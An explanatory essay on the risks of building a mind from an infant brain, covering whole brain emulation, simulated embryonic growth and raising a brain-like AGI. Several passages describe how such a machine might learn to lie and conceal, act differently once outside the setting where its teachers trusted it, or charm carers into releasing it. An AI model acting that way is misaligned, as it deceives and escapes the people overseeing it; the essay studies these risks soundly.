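# Risks of creating a mind from an infant brain raised in a rich environment

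## What does it mean to start a mind from an infant brain, and why would anyone do it?

An infant-based approach to artificial intelligence is any plan to create a mind that begins in an infant-like state and becomes capable by developing. Nobody has built such a mind. Proposals go back to 1950, and they differ mainly in what the builders would take from biology. They might copy the brain of an actual infant, the process by which an embryo grows a brain, or only the general principles by which brains learn and come to want things. In each case, the builders make only the beginning of a mind, which then needs a body, surroundings and company to develop, as a human child does.

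An adult human mind is shaped by both its brain and its upbringing. A builder who gets either one wrong may create a mind that suffers or endangers other people, and may not find out until the mind has grown.

### Whole brain emulation

The more literal proposals rest on whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. The usual starting point is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its basic method is to scan the structure of a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run the model on suitable hardware.

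They separate emulation from simulation, and the difference matters here. Treat a brain as a system with an internal state x(t), which changes under a rule f in response to inputs I and produces outputs O through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if, when both start from nearly the same state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its rule F also matches the first system's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. So a program that has learned to type what Alice would type is at best a simulation of Alice, because an emulation would also have to produce those words by the same internal process.

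Brains probably fail the strict version of this test because they are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting state grow until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the copy stay within the range of what one would expect from the original if it had been exposed to the same noise. This standard is usable for an adult, since people who knew the original can judge whether the copy still seems like her. It is much less useful for an infant, because there is no adult original to compare with and the expected range includes every adult the infant might have become.

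The recipe also requires very little understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change would be enough, and they grant that someone could have all of it without knowing how the parts produce intelligence or consciousness. This is a large part of the recipe's appeal to engineers, because they can use measurements in place of a theory of the mind, which nobody has. But the people running an emulation might be unable to explain why it behaves as it does.

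A brain model also needs a body and an environment. In the roadmap's design, a body simulator turns the brain's motor signals into movement and sends sensations back, while an environment simulator maintains the world in which the body moves. A robot body in the real world could replace both. Crude versions could be enough for early emulations. Over longer periods, embodiment and communication become important, and the roadmap cites experiments in which people deprived of sensation or movement showed intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. Those people were adults whose minds had already developed, whereas an infant brain would also need its body and environment to provide the experiences of childhood.

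None of this is close to possible for humans. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), nobody has yet recorded the full brain of any organism at single-neuron resolution, and a human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fruit fly's.

### Scanning an infant

An infant emulation is a whole brain emulation made from a scan of an infant's brain. It uses the same machinery as an adult emulation. An adult's brain already holds a language, skills, memories and a character, so a good enough copy would have them too, whereas an infant's brain holds the means to acquire them. If the emulation reproduces the infant's connections correctly but not how connections form and disappear, the error might hardly show on the first day but could dominate the result ten years later.

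Sandberg and Bostrom consider it harder to scan a living brain without damaging it than to slice preserved tissue and image the slices. Using the slicing method on a healthy infant would mean killing the infant, so the brain would have to come from one who had already died and whose brain was preserved in time. An adult could volunteer in advance, but an infant's parents would have to make the decision, which would affect a mind that might live for a very long time.

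### Growing a brain in simulation

A grown emulation is a simulated brain that develops from an embryonic state. It avoids the donor problem because it doesn't require a scan of a finished brain. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* (Knight Lee, 2025), a forum essay, gives the most explicit description. It opens with a warning that it is very speculative and that Knight Lee has no expertise in the field.

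Lee would build upwards in stages. Chemistry simulations yield models of proteins, protein models yield models of organelles (the working parts inside a cell), and organelle models yield models of whole cells. Simulated cells then divide, move and connect as the cells of an embryo do, until there is a brain. The procedure at each stage is the same:

1. Run a simulation of the lower-level mechanics and adjust it until it fits measured data.
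2. Train a cheaper model to reproduce the behaviour of that simulation.
3. Use the cheaper model as the building block for the next stage up.

The reason for going through the lower levels is that it requires less data. A simulation may contain a million copies of the same component, all sharing one set of parameters, so it has far fewer parameters to estimate than a model of equal size fitted directly to a brain. Lee notes that this works only if the real system is also made of many parts that share parameters.

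The case for feasibility has two steps, and the second is weaker. First, any useful emulation has to learn, and learning involves neurons forming and pruning connections, so anyone who can emulate an adult must already have modelled part of brain development. Second, Lee infers from this that going back to the very start might not be much harder. That is doubtful, because adult learning adjusts an existing structure, whereas an embryo has to build one, with many more kinds of cell, and small errors in simulated cell division can accumulate over many rounds.

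Lee also argues that a cell's behaviour can be hard to understand yet take little computation to simulate. A human cell carries about 750 megabytes of information in its DNA, and Lee supposes that it performs fewer computations that matter than a cheap computer does. As support, Lee cites AI systems that have already found shortcuts through hard physics. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, did far better than earlier methods, and another system reproduced the quantum behaviour of potassium atoms. Both are real achievements, but predicting a protein's shape falls far short of simulating a cell in which thousands of kinds of protein interact. Lee acknowledges this gap, and expects the project to succeed only if the world pauses work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) for a long time.

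Lee's proposal is "scanless" only in the sense that it doesn't require a scan of a complete, finished brain. Lee would start with roundworms, work up through larger animals, and check the simulated human embryo against scans of a few cubic millimetres of fetal brain.

### Raising a machine

The remaining route is brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) that uses the brain's learning and motivation principles without copying any particular brain. In the infant-based version, it would start out ignorant and people would raise it.

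Alan Turing described an early version of this idea in the last section of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). He needed a way to program a machine that could win his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He guessed that this would take about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day and calculated that sixty people would need fifty years to finish, even if they discarded none of their work, so he wanted a faster method.

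Turing noticed that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. So he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If there is so little mechanism, something like it should be easy to program, and teaching it should take about as much work as teaching a human child.

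Turing did not expect to get the child machine right on the first attempt. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another and keep whichever did better. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. It should be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can design a change to fix it.

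Turing thought the machine could be taught even if it lacked legs and perhaps eyes, because Helen Keller's education showed that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He would use rewards and punishments, where a punishment signal makes whatever shortly preceded it less likely to recur and a reward signal makes it more likely. But the information a pupil gets from these signals can't exceed the number of signals given, so most of the teaching would have to be done through a language for giving orders. He taught one simple child machine a few things, but thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

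The comparison of an infant's brain to a notebook is the part that has aged worst. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that a baby's brain only looks simple because a baby does so little. The brain already has a complicated set of drives that determine how the child responds to whatever its parents do. Some children learn cruelty and others kindness, and the human brain is in some sense predisposed to both.

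Later advocates of raising a machine tend to build more into it from the start. *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, an entry for an essay prize, rejects the hope of writing human interests into a reward formula. It argues for a machine that is human-like in much more than its perception, and that people would raise much as they raise a child. Designers of any such machine must decide what to do about innate drives, the inborn circuits, including social ones, that make some things rewarding or unpleasant before any learning. An infant emulation would inherit these drives from its donor, even if nobody understood them. A grown emulation would have them if the simulated growth went right. A brain-like AGI would have only the ones its designers managed to write.

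### Why start so early?

Turing wanted to save labour. Education would do work that programmers would otherwise have to do by hand, and this still helps anyone who can specify how a mind learns more easily than what it should know. Lee focuses instead on avoiding a brain scan, which is very hard to do. An emulation that is grown doesn't need a scan, while an infant emulation still does, though not of an adult brain.

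Another motive is that the resulting mind would resemble a human one. Lee thinks the main danger from superintelligence is a mind that gives no weight to anything people value, and that a simulated human is much less likely to be such a mind than a language model trained ever more heavily on math and programming problems. This is a reason to prefer emulations in general, but not to start with an infant brain in particular, because an adult emulation would have the same advantage.

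Starting out weak is more specific to infants. A newborn can do very little harm. Its carers are stronger and know more, and they have years to notice a problem and respond. The same could hold for an artificial infant during its childhood, but software need not run at the speed of biology. At a thousand times human speed, twenty years of growing up would take about a week, and the carers would have to either slow the child down or leave most of its care to something as fast as it is.

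Adaptability is another reason to start from an infant brain. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy that runs on brain emulations, or "ems". Someone scans a human, trains the resulting em for a job and copies it a million times. These ems would live mostly in virtual surroundings, at unusual speeds and among copies of themselves. People scanned in middle age would be like immigrants to that world. Minds that grew up in it would probably fit it better, as children who move to a new country learn its language more easily than their parents do, and employers would value them more for it.

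Some of the economics favour adults, however. A young emulation needs years of subjective time before it is worth employing, so a firm in a hurry would scan a trained adult, and adult emulations would probably come first. Young ones might follow for other reasons. Emulated adults may still want children. Growing an embryo in software kills nobody, which could make it easier to permit than destructive scanning. It is also easy to repeat, so a laboratory unsure of its model of development could start many simulated embryos, varying the model each time, until one worked. This is Turing's search for a good child machine, except that the discarded attempts would be simulated human beings at some stage of development.

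These motives can conflict. Someone who wants an infant because it is weak and correctable has reason to keep the childhood long and well supervised, while someone who wants a productive worker, or wants to build a human-like mind before a rival does, has reason to make it short.

### The argument that it could go wrong

No single text sets out the whole case against starting from an infant. Assembled from several authors, it runs like this:

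1. Whether a mind turns out human-like depends on its brain and its environment together.
2. Either of them can be wrong in ways that the builders do not notice.
3. The mind that results may be highly capable.
4. Therefore the attempt can produce a harmful mind.

AISafety.info's *Why can't we just make a "child AI" and raise it?*, a short answer for general readers, comes closest to a complete statement of the argument. It argues that a child can learn English or Chinese but a cat can't, no matter how patiently someone teaches it, because the cat has the wrong nature. Learning values also takes the right equipment, which in humans is fragile and poorly understood. According to the answer, even in a brain that otherwise works, a few changes in genes or environment can produce a sociopath, who understands other people's values perfectly well but has no inner motive to act on them.

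That covers the first premise and part of the second. The AISafety.info complaint is about AIs whose internals are vastly different from a human's, so this half of it is much weaker against a faithful infant emulation, which would have human internals. The point about sociopaths still applies in full because it concerns human brains. Turing was not worried about these risks, but he states the first premise neutrally when he traces the adult mind to its initial state, its education and its other experience.

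Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil would do. *The challenges of bringing up AIs*, a forum essay, explains why it is risky to rely on good behaviour to predict what a machine will do. A machine that acts like a well-brought-up child may have become friendly, but it may instead have learned to lie and conceal, or it may behave quite differently once it leaves the setting where its teachers came to trust it. It may also have formed the wrong idea of what counts as a human, or as suffering, because the right idea seemed too obvious to teach. Human parents face milder versions of these doubts, but they can usually assume that their child's mind works much as their own does.

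Even an ordinary emulated person would be unusually powerful because it could be copied and run at high speed, and Lee expects that turning a simulated human into a human-like superintelligence would be easier than building the simulated human in the first place. A mind started from an infant brain may not become this capable. A badly made infant might fail to develop, and a mind that never learns to speak would not be a threat. People worry about cases in which the damage spares intelligence but impairs something else, such as conscience. Sociopaths show that this combination can occur.

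The conclusion is only that the attempt *can* go wrong, which is hard to deny, since ordinary births and ordinary homes sometimes produce dangerous people. The dispute is over how often an artificial childhood would do so and how much worse the result would be. The answer depends largely on whether the brain and its upbringing fall within the human range, meaning the spread of brains, upbringings and circumstances found among actual people. Most combinations within that range produce somebody whom others can live with, so development evidently works despite a lot of variation. An engineered brain and an engineered nursery might both fall outside the range, and the human record would then be a much poorer guide.

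So far, "harmful" has meant both that a mind is dangerous to others and that the mind itself is badly harmed. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) treat creating AI systems that threaten humanity and mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration as separate dangers, both of which an acceptable course of AI development has to avoid. Lee compares the two directly, writing that an "unhappy simulated human may be as bad as a misaligned AI", meaning an AI whose goals conflict with ours.

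The argument that such a mind could endanger others depends on the third premise, because a mind must have some capability before it can threaten anyone. The argument that the mind itself could be harmed doesn't require any capability, and the clearest case is a helpless infant in distress. That argument assumes instead that the infant is a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. Turing could set this assumption aside by noting that his definitions of reward and punishment did not presuppose any feelings in the machine. The builder of an infant emulation would find that harder to say, because the aim is to copy the processes that occur in a baby's brain when it is in pain.

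The two concerns can also conflict in practice. The obvious way to protect the world from an untested mind is to shut it away and let few people near it, but doing that to an infant would be a form of neglect.

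## What would have to be copied or grown, and where could it go wrong?

Building an emulated infant's brain would require knowing its wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which and how strongly. It would also require knowing the rules that govern its cells, meaning how a neuron responds to its inputs and how the neuron and its connections change as a result.

Because an infant's brain has so little stored in it, an infant emulation depends much more on the rules than an adult emulation does. If an emulation is grown rather than copied, the rules have to produce all of its wiring. This reliance on rules is a disadvantage of starting from an infant, because neuroscientists are much better at mapping wiring than at working out rules.

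### Reading the wiring, learning the rules

To map wiring, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The images show the shapes of cells well, but according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, they contain minimal information about the receptors at synapses (the junctions between neurons) or about ion channels, the pores that carry a neuron's electrical currents. Receptors and channels affect how strong a connection is and how readily a neuron fires.

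A map of a brain's connections may not show whether each one excites or inhibits the next cell. The neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cori Bargmann raised this in 2013 when they asked what else modellers would need to know. More than a decade later, according to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, maps of the fly's wiring still lacked that information, so modellers have to infer it from other evidence.

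PZ Myers, a biologist who had prepared zebrafish brains for electron microscopy, made a harsher complaint in *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012). He wrote that cells start to degenerate while the preservative is still reaching them, and that even very fast freezing keeps tissue in excellent condition only within about 5 micrometres of the surface. He concluded that a scan would record a dying brain. It would also miss the epigenetic state of each cell nucleus, the chemical marks that help determine which genes a cell uses. Researchers have since mapped whole fly brains from preserved tissue, so preservation is good enough for tracing wiring, at least in small brains. His point about the chemical marks still stands, and it matters more for an infant because those marks influence what a cell does later.

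The rules have to come largely from living tissue. Researchers record neurons at work, sometimes switch particular ones on or off, and adjust the equations in a model until its neurons behave like the real ones. This takes a lot of data. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons estimates that a model of one neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of adjustable numbers. He considers the lack of this data, rather than of computing power, the field's central problem.

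The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, yet nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the worm, concludes in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. Modellers therefore also need recordings of the neurons' activity, but these are incomplete. Schons explains that the worm twists and crawls so quickly that the best recordings capture about half the neurons of an immobilised worm and less than a third of those in a moving one.

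### The slow processes

Brain processes run at very different speeds, and the fastest are the best understood. A neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes to hours. Sandberg and Bostrom note in their 2008 roadmap that synaptic spines, the tiny knobs on which many synapses sit, can appear or vanish within hours to days even in adults, and that a neuron's branches grow and retract over months. New neurons take more than a week to join an adult brain.

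Someone emulating an adult can skip some of this. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest ignoring new neurons if the emulation only has to work faithfully for a few days and doesn't have to form lasting memories, but an infant emulation that worked for only a few days would be pointless. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* rates models on how much change they can represent. A model at the top of its scale would have connections that grow and disappear, and would keep learning for years. An infant emulation would have to reach that level, though an adult emulation might be useful well below it.

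A young child's cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, forms many more synapses than it will keep and then prunes the excess through childhood and adolescence. An emulation needs rules for where synapses form, how activity protects some of them, and when pruning slows down. A scan of a newborn can't supply these rules, because it shows only one moment in the process.

Myelination, in which support cells called glia wrap neurons' long output fibres in fatty insulation, is slower still and continues into adulthood. The insulation makes signals travel faster, which changes when signals from different places arrive at the same neuron. Unlike a scan of an adult, which shows the insulation more or less complete, a scan of a newborn is missing most of it, so the builders would have to know which fibres to insulate and when.

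All of this depends on gene expression, the process by which a cell uses its genes to make proteins. Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible emulations on eleven levels of detail, from crude models of brain regions down to quantum physics. Most of the experts at their workshop thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough, but gene expression is included only from level 7. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating a human brain would take 10^18 calculations a second at level 4 and 10^26 at level 7, a hundred million times as many.

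That figure is probably too high for an infant emulation. It is based on updating every protein concentration ten thousand times a second, but many changes in gene expression take minutes or hours, so a program could update them far less often. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that simulating new cells and branches would need little computing power compared with simulating neural activity. But a programmer can simplify a process only after learning which parts of it matter, and for most of brain development nobody knows that yet.

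### The body and its surroundings

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish adequate simulated bodies and surroundings, which give the brain enough of the right information to function, from convincing ones, which feel nearly or wholly like the originals. Early emulations would need only adequate versions, which already looked manageable in 2008, when a model of the human skeleton with 200 bones ran on an ordinary workstation. Convincing surroundings for all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations a second, a tiny fraction of what the brain would need, but nobody had yet simulated smell or taste for virtual reality.

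*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* suggests that convincing surroundings might be necessary only where the long-term mental well-being of emulated humans or other mammals is at stake. It would be at stake for any emulated infant, because the infant is meant to grow up there. An adult might find a merely adequate world confining but would at least remember a better one. Better graphics would not provide what the infant needs from the people in that world.

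Copying the brain without the spinal cord could harm an infant more than an adult. The cord does some learning of its own, so a copy of the brain alone would lose part of the person's control over the body. One remedy is to attach a generic simulated cord and wait for brain and cord to adapt to each other. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this could take months of the emulation's own time, with the body essentially paralysed. An adult can get through months of rehabilitation, but an infant might lose those months from a sensitive period, when certain experiences have a large effect that is hard to obtain later.

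In the comments under his post, Myers argued that a fast brain without suitable surroundings would be in a sensory deprivation tank. He doubted that anyone could understand a brain apart from the body's physiology, hormones and senses. Another commenter, Marcus Ranum, predicted that the mind might break down. A brain that stopped receiving signals from its heart might be too alarmed to think about anything else, or might feel severe pain in a phantom body.

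A commenter, Andrew G., agreed that a simulated brain without sensation would soon go mad but denied that this ruled out emulation. He argued that anyone with enough computing power to simulate a brain could easily add a body and a world, because these have fewer connections to simulate. He also disputed Myers's suggestion that the brain would have to run at normal speed, because the interactions between its parts would all be in the same simulation and speed up together.

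Andrew G.'s argument is the stronger one for adults, and the roadmap devotes a chapter each to the body and the environment. His argument is weaker for infants, because a child's body helps build the brain as well as supplying it with signals. Thyroid hormone is the clearest example. A baby born with too little of it can look healthy for weeks but, without treatment, develops a lasting intellectual disability, which is why many countries test every newborn. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that simple models of hormones and nutrients might be enough to give an emulation realistic responses to hunger and eating. A simple model might leave out the thyroid, and then nobody would think to test for a shortage of its hormone. The simulated body would also have to grow and go through puberty, since a child who kept a newborn's limbs could hardly learn to walk.

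### How far the field has got

The table shows the state of the work in four animals, using figures from Schons and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed wiring map | Most extensive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in ten animals | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole adult brain | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
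| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the brain, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | All 86 billion neurons, with guessed wiring |

The fly model is the most impressive of these because it combines a real wiring map with behaviour that researchers can check. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, and its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain to prevent interference, and the model could not learn.

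The human simulation is less complete than its entry suggests. Researchers at Fudan University in China ran it on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. They guessed its wiring from one researcher's MRI scan, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron roughly a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it should have. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed for about five minutes of brain time. At that rate, eighteen years of childhood would take 2,160 years. Faster computers could fix the speed but wouldn't supply the missing wiring. In the largest detailed map of human brain tissue, people have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

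The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate that a complete mouse map will take another 10 to 15 years, while Schons thinks one could be made in about five years for $100 million. He is counting on a gel that swells brain tissue until light microscopes can see its fine structure, protein labels that give neurons distinct colours, and better tracing software. He expects human emulation to take decades more, and other kinds of AI may well come first. Cheaper maps will most help people who want to copy adults, because mapping reveals the brain's wiring much faster than its rules.

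Few maps show how wiring changes as an animal grows. The worm has the best record, with maps from five developmental stages. The fruit fly has complete maps of a larva's brain and an adult's. Because mapping destroys the brain, each series shows different animals at different ages. That works fairly well for worms, whose wiring varies little between individuals. Children differ in many ways unrelated to age, so a human series would be much harder to interpret. Recordings of brain activity don't make up for the missing maps, because in every species they cover at most a hundredth of a lifetime.

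No one has emulated an animal's development, and by a demanding standard no one has emulated an adult animal either. Schons thinks a proper emulation needs a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like systems, and wiring that changes with activity, and no existing model has all of these. Researchers have simulated parts of development. The roadmap mentions NETMORPH, a program that grows artificial neurons and joins them into networks, as a way to make test data for brain-mapping software. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) lists a project by Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey on computational modelling of neural development. Simulating an embryo's growth into an animal with a working brain would be a much larger undertaking.

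### A thousand numbers

Suppose that growing a brain depends on 1,000 numbers, such as how fast certain cells divide and how far a chemical signal spreads. Suppose also that each number has a 99% chance of being close enough to the truth, and that an error in one says nothing about errors in the others. The chance that all of them are close enough is then

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 0.004%. If each number has a 99.9% chance, the result is about 37%. To have a 99% chance of getting the whole set right, the builders could afford an error rate of only about one in 100,000 for each number. These figures are made up, and nobody knows how many such numbers a human brain would need, but they show why a builder who is nearly always right about the details can still be wrong about the whole.

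The numbers would not be independent, however, because many would come from the same experiments on the same tissue. They would tend to be right or wrong together. If the 1,000 numbers fell into ten groups of 100, and each group had a 99% chance of being entirely right and was otherwise entirely wrong, the chance of getting everything right would rise to about 90%. But a failure in any group would make a hundred numbers wrong at once, perhaps all in the same direction.

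The effect of each number also depends on the others. If neurons excite each other slightly too much, stronger inhibition can make up for it, so a value that would be harmful in one model may be fine in another. Builders would use this by tuning many numbers together. Knight Lee's plan for growing a brain in simulation, for instance, is to adjust the simulation at each stage until it fits measured data. But a model tuned this way may fit only because two errors cancel out in the newborn, and they may no longer cancel out at the age of ten.

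Biological development also corrects many of its own errors, which is a better reason for optimism. Embryos make extra neurons, and many of those that fail to form useful connections die, which helps match the number of neurons to the number needed. Neurons that fire too much or too little adjust their own sensitivity. Neural activity refines connections that genes specify only roughly. Human genes, pregnancies and homes vary a lot, yet most children still develop a working brain, so a wide range of values must be good enough for many of the thousand numbers.

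Builders get this protection only if they copy the machinery that provides it. If a simulated neuron adjusts its sensitivity towards the wrong level, the mechanism meant to correct errors will keep introducing one. Biological embryos with severe faults also often die early in pregnancy, which eliminates many of the worst failures. A simulated embryo with such a fault would keep growing unless the builders had modelled the cause of death.

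Real brains cannot always correct their own faults either. A fault in a single gene, MECP2, causes most cases of Rett syndrome. Children with the condition usually seem to develop normally for the first six to eighteen months and then lose speech and the use of their hands.

### No finished original

The symptoms of Rett syndrome appear late, which would worry anyone building an infant brain. Parents and doctors can recognise the condition because other children have had it, but the builders of an emulation could introduce a fault that no child has had, and they would have no grown person to compare it with.

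People who knew the original could catch many faults in an adult emulation within hours, before anyone gave it a job or copied it. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's test, an emulation captures a particular individual if its activity resembles the scanned brain's more than any other brain's.

With an infant, the builders would have to use a looser standard that Sandberg and Bostrom call species-generic emulation, which requires the full range of normal human behaviour and the full capacity to learn. The only way to check the capacity to learn is to let the emulation learn, and a full check would take a whole childhood. Until then, its carers could compare it with growth charts and developmental milestones, but these allow for wide variation. Healthy babies may start walking at nine months or at seventeen, so a fault that delayed walking by three months might seem normal.

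Slow faults are especially hard to catch. If an emulation loses 1% more of its remaining synapses each year than it should, the shortfall after a month is less than 0.1%, which no test of behaviour would find. After twenty years it is about 18%. The builders could compare the emulation's synapse counts with published averages for each age, but those averages come from different people who died at different ages, and the variation between them would hide a 1% error.

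An identical twin would be a better comparison. If the infant whose brain was scanned had a surviving twin, the builders could compare the emulation with that twin as both grew up. An emulation that was grown rather than copied could use the genes of a living adult, who would be something like its much older twin. But even real twins differ in health and character, so a difference would not prove that the emulation was faulty.

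Testing the method on animals is more practical. A worm grows up in about three days and a mouse in about two months, so researchers could grow many emulated ones and compare them with large numbers of real animals. This would catch errors in emulating the biology that worms, mice and humans share. It would be less useful for checking what is unusual in humans, such as language and a cortex that takes more than twenty years to mature.

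If an emulated child began to behave strangely at six, its carers would have to find out whether the cause was an error in the brain, something in the simulated surroundings or something they had done themselves. Unlike real parents, the builders could start several copies of the same newborn brain, raise them in different homes and see whether the same trouble appeared in all of them. But each copy would have to live through six years of childhood to produce one result.

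## Is a good upbringing enough to produce a good mind?

Builders who can't fully check an infant brain for faults might still hope that a loving home would make up for any they miss. In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), the AI researchers Bieger, Thórisson and Wang make the best case for relying on upbringing. They argue that proper education is the best hope for a safe AGI.

Bieger and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove a design for a general AI safe. Such an AI has to cope with surroundings its designers did not foresee, so it has to learn, and its later behaviour will depend on what it has learned. The researchers conclude that nobody could predict that behaviour very far ahead, even with the full source code.

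They offer no proof, but argue that the machine would start out harmless. They expect a practical AGI to begin like Turing's child machine, knowing too little to charm its carers into releasing it or to hide how clever it was. To become dangerous it would need more hardware, better software, more knowledge or new skills, and its carers could watch for these and withhold them. They point out that even the most extreme forecasts of runaway improvement do not have a machine go from harmless to a threat to humanity in one step, so the carers would have time to intervene. Meanwhile, the carers would teach the machine peaceful ways to reach its goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships.

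A machine that starts out weak is easier to stop. But Bieger and colleagues also think an AI is unlikely to consider using skills in which it has had no training, which is hard to reconcile with their requirement that an AGI handle situations nobody foresaw. A machine that can do that can probably work out skills nobody taught it. Their premise about babies is also dated. Developers train a language model on an enormous body of human writing before they teach it how to behave, so it already knows more than a newborn when that teaching begins.

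A larger gap is that Bieger and colleagues don't explain which motivations would lead a machine to value relationships after being taught about them. They accept that nature matters as well as nurture, and that experience acts on whatever motivations the machine had to begin with. Without the right motivations, the machine might learn only that its teachers value relationships.

Human parents seem to manage to raise good minds. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik points out that parents have always had to produce independent, intelligent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. She thinks people who want AI to share human goals should study how carers do this. But she also says that passing on a culture depends on sophisticated abilities in both the carer and the child, such as working out what other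 people are thinking. A machine would need the abilities the child brings.

In his book *Raising AI*, De Kai, a pioneer of online translation, argues that the public are AI's parents because AI copies people as children copy their parents. The review *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations* supports the idea of raising AI but argues that De Kai has picked the wrong parents, since children also copy classmates and neighbours, and ordinary users have no control over a model's early surroundings. It argues that the engineers who train a model are more like its parents, and that the scientists who design learning algorithms are closer to evolution because those scientists determine what kinds of mind are possible.

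Human parents raise children whose brains evolution has already shaped. The builders of an artificial infant would have to create that innate structure themselves, copy it from a real brain, or leave it out.

### The lever and the machinery

In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who want to raise an AI in a loving family have forgotten evolution's part in producing a mind. The title comes from a television story he heard second-hand. In the story, a starship captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pries a control lever off its bridge and takes it home. His own ship can then pass through asteroids too.

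Parents can easily give upbringing too much credit for how a child's mind develops. They can see themselves being kind or strict and see the child respond, but they can't see the parts of the brain that produce the response. Since nearly every child has those parts, parents rarely find out what happens without them.

Yudkowsky's main step comes from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and a connection between the sensor and the fur. If the fur takes f units of genetic instruction, the sensor s and the connection w, then

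permanent fur costs f,
fur in response to cold costs f + s + w.

When an animal's coat grows after a move to a cold place, the cold only triggers the growth. Growing a coat in response to cold takes more inherited machinery than simply growing one, but someone watching may give the cold all the credit.

Yudkowsky thinks culture works the same way. Children do not simply copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a jumble of languages without a proper grammar turn it into a language that has one, as happened with creoles. Soviet educators could not turn children into selfless workers because, he argues, no known childhood sets off that response in humans. Humans do tend to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred, which he attributes to natural selection.

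Kind parenting therefore acts on something in a child that an AI may not have. His example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and would still want only that after a childhood with loving parents.

So far the argument is sound. Yudkowsky then claims that unconditional niceness is easier to program than niceness that depends on a kind upbringing, so anyone who can't program the first certainly can't program the second. This doesn't follow in general, because a learner can get part of the response itself from its surroundings. A child's genes contain no English words, for instance. Let n be the instructions needed to specify niceness in full, m the part that a learner can pick up from other people, and l the machinery it needs to pick that part up and act on it. Then

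built-in niceness costs n,
learned niceness costs n − m + l,

and the learned kind is cheaper whenever m is larger than l. Much of human kindness depends on details, such as what counts as a promise or an insult in a particular place, so m could be very large.

This does not make a loving home sufficient, because somebody still has to supply l. Yudkowsky agrees that some information has to come from the environment, but he thinks the main difficulty is structuring the AI's response to it. He was writing about programmers who would have to specify that response themselves, whereas someone who scans an infant's brain might obtain the response without understanding it.

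### How a grown mind depends on its childhood

In a comment on the essay, Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em*, agreed that it isn't enough to treat an AI program like a human child, but asked whether they could also agree that the state of a grown AI would depend on the environment it was raised in. Yudkowsky agreed, provided that this meant the grown AI would depend on its environment in whatever way its programmers had made the child AI depend on it.

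An adult mind depends on both the environment it grew up in and the rule that determines how that environment shapes it. Hanson argues that changing the environment can change the result, while Yudkowsky argues that the builders choose the rule, knowingly or not. In the paperclip example, the rule produces the same goal in every environment. In humans, evolution produced a rule under which kind treatment often leads to kindness. How much upbringing matters for an AI therefore depends on the rule its builders have made, so there is no general answer.

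Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, puts the requirement in a formula:

appropriate innate social instincts + appropriate life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values

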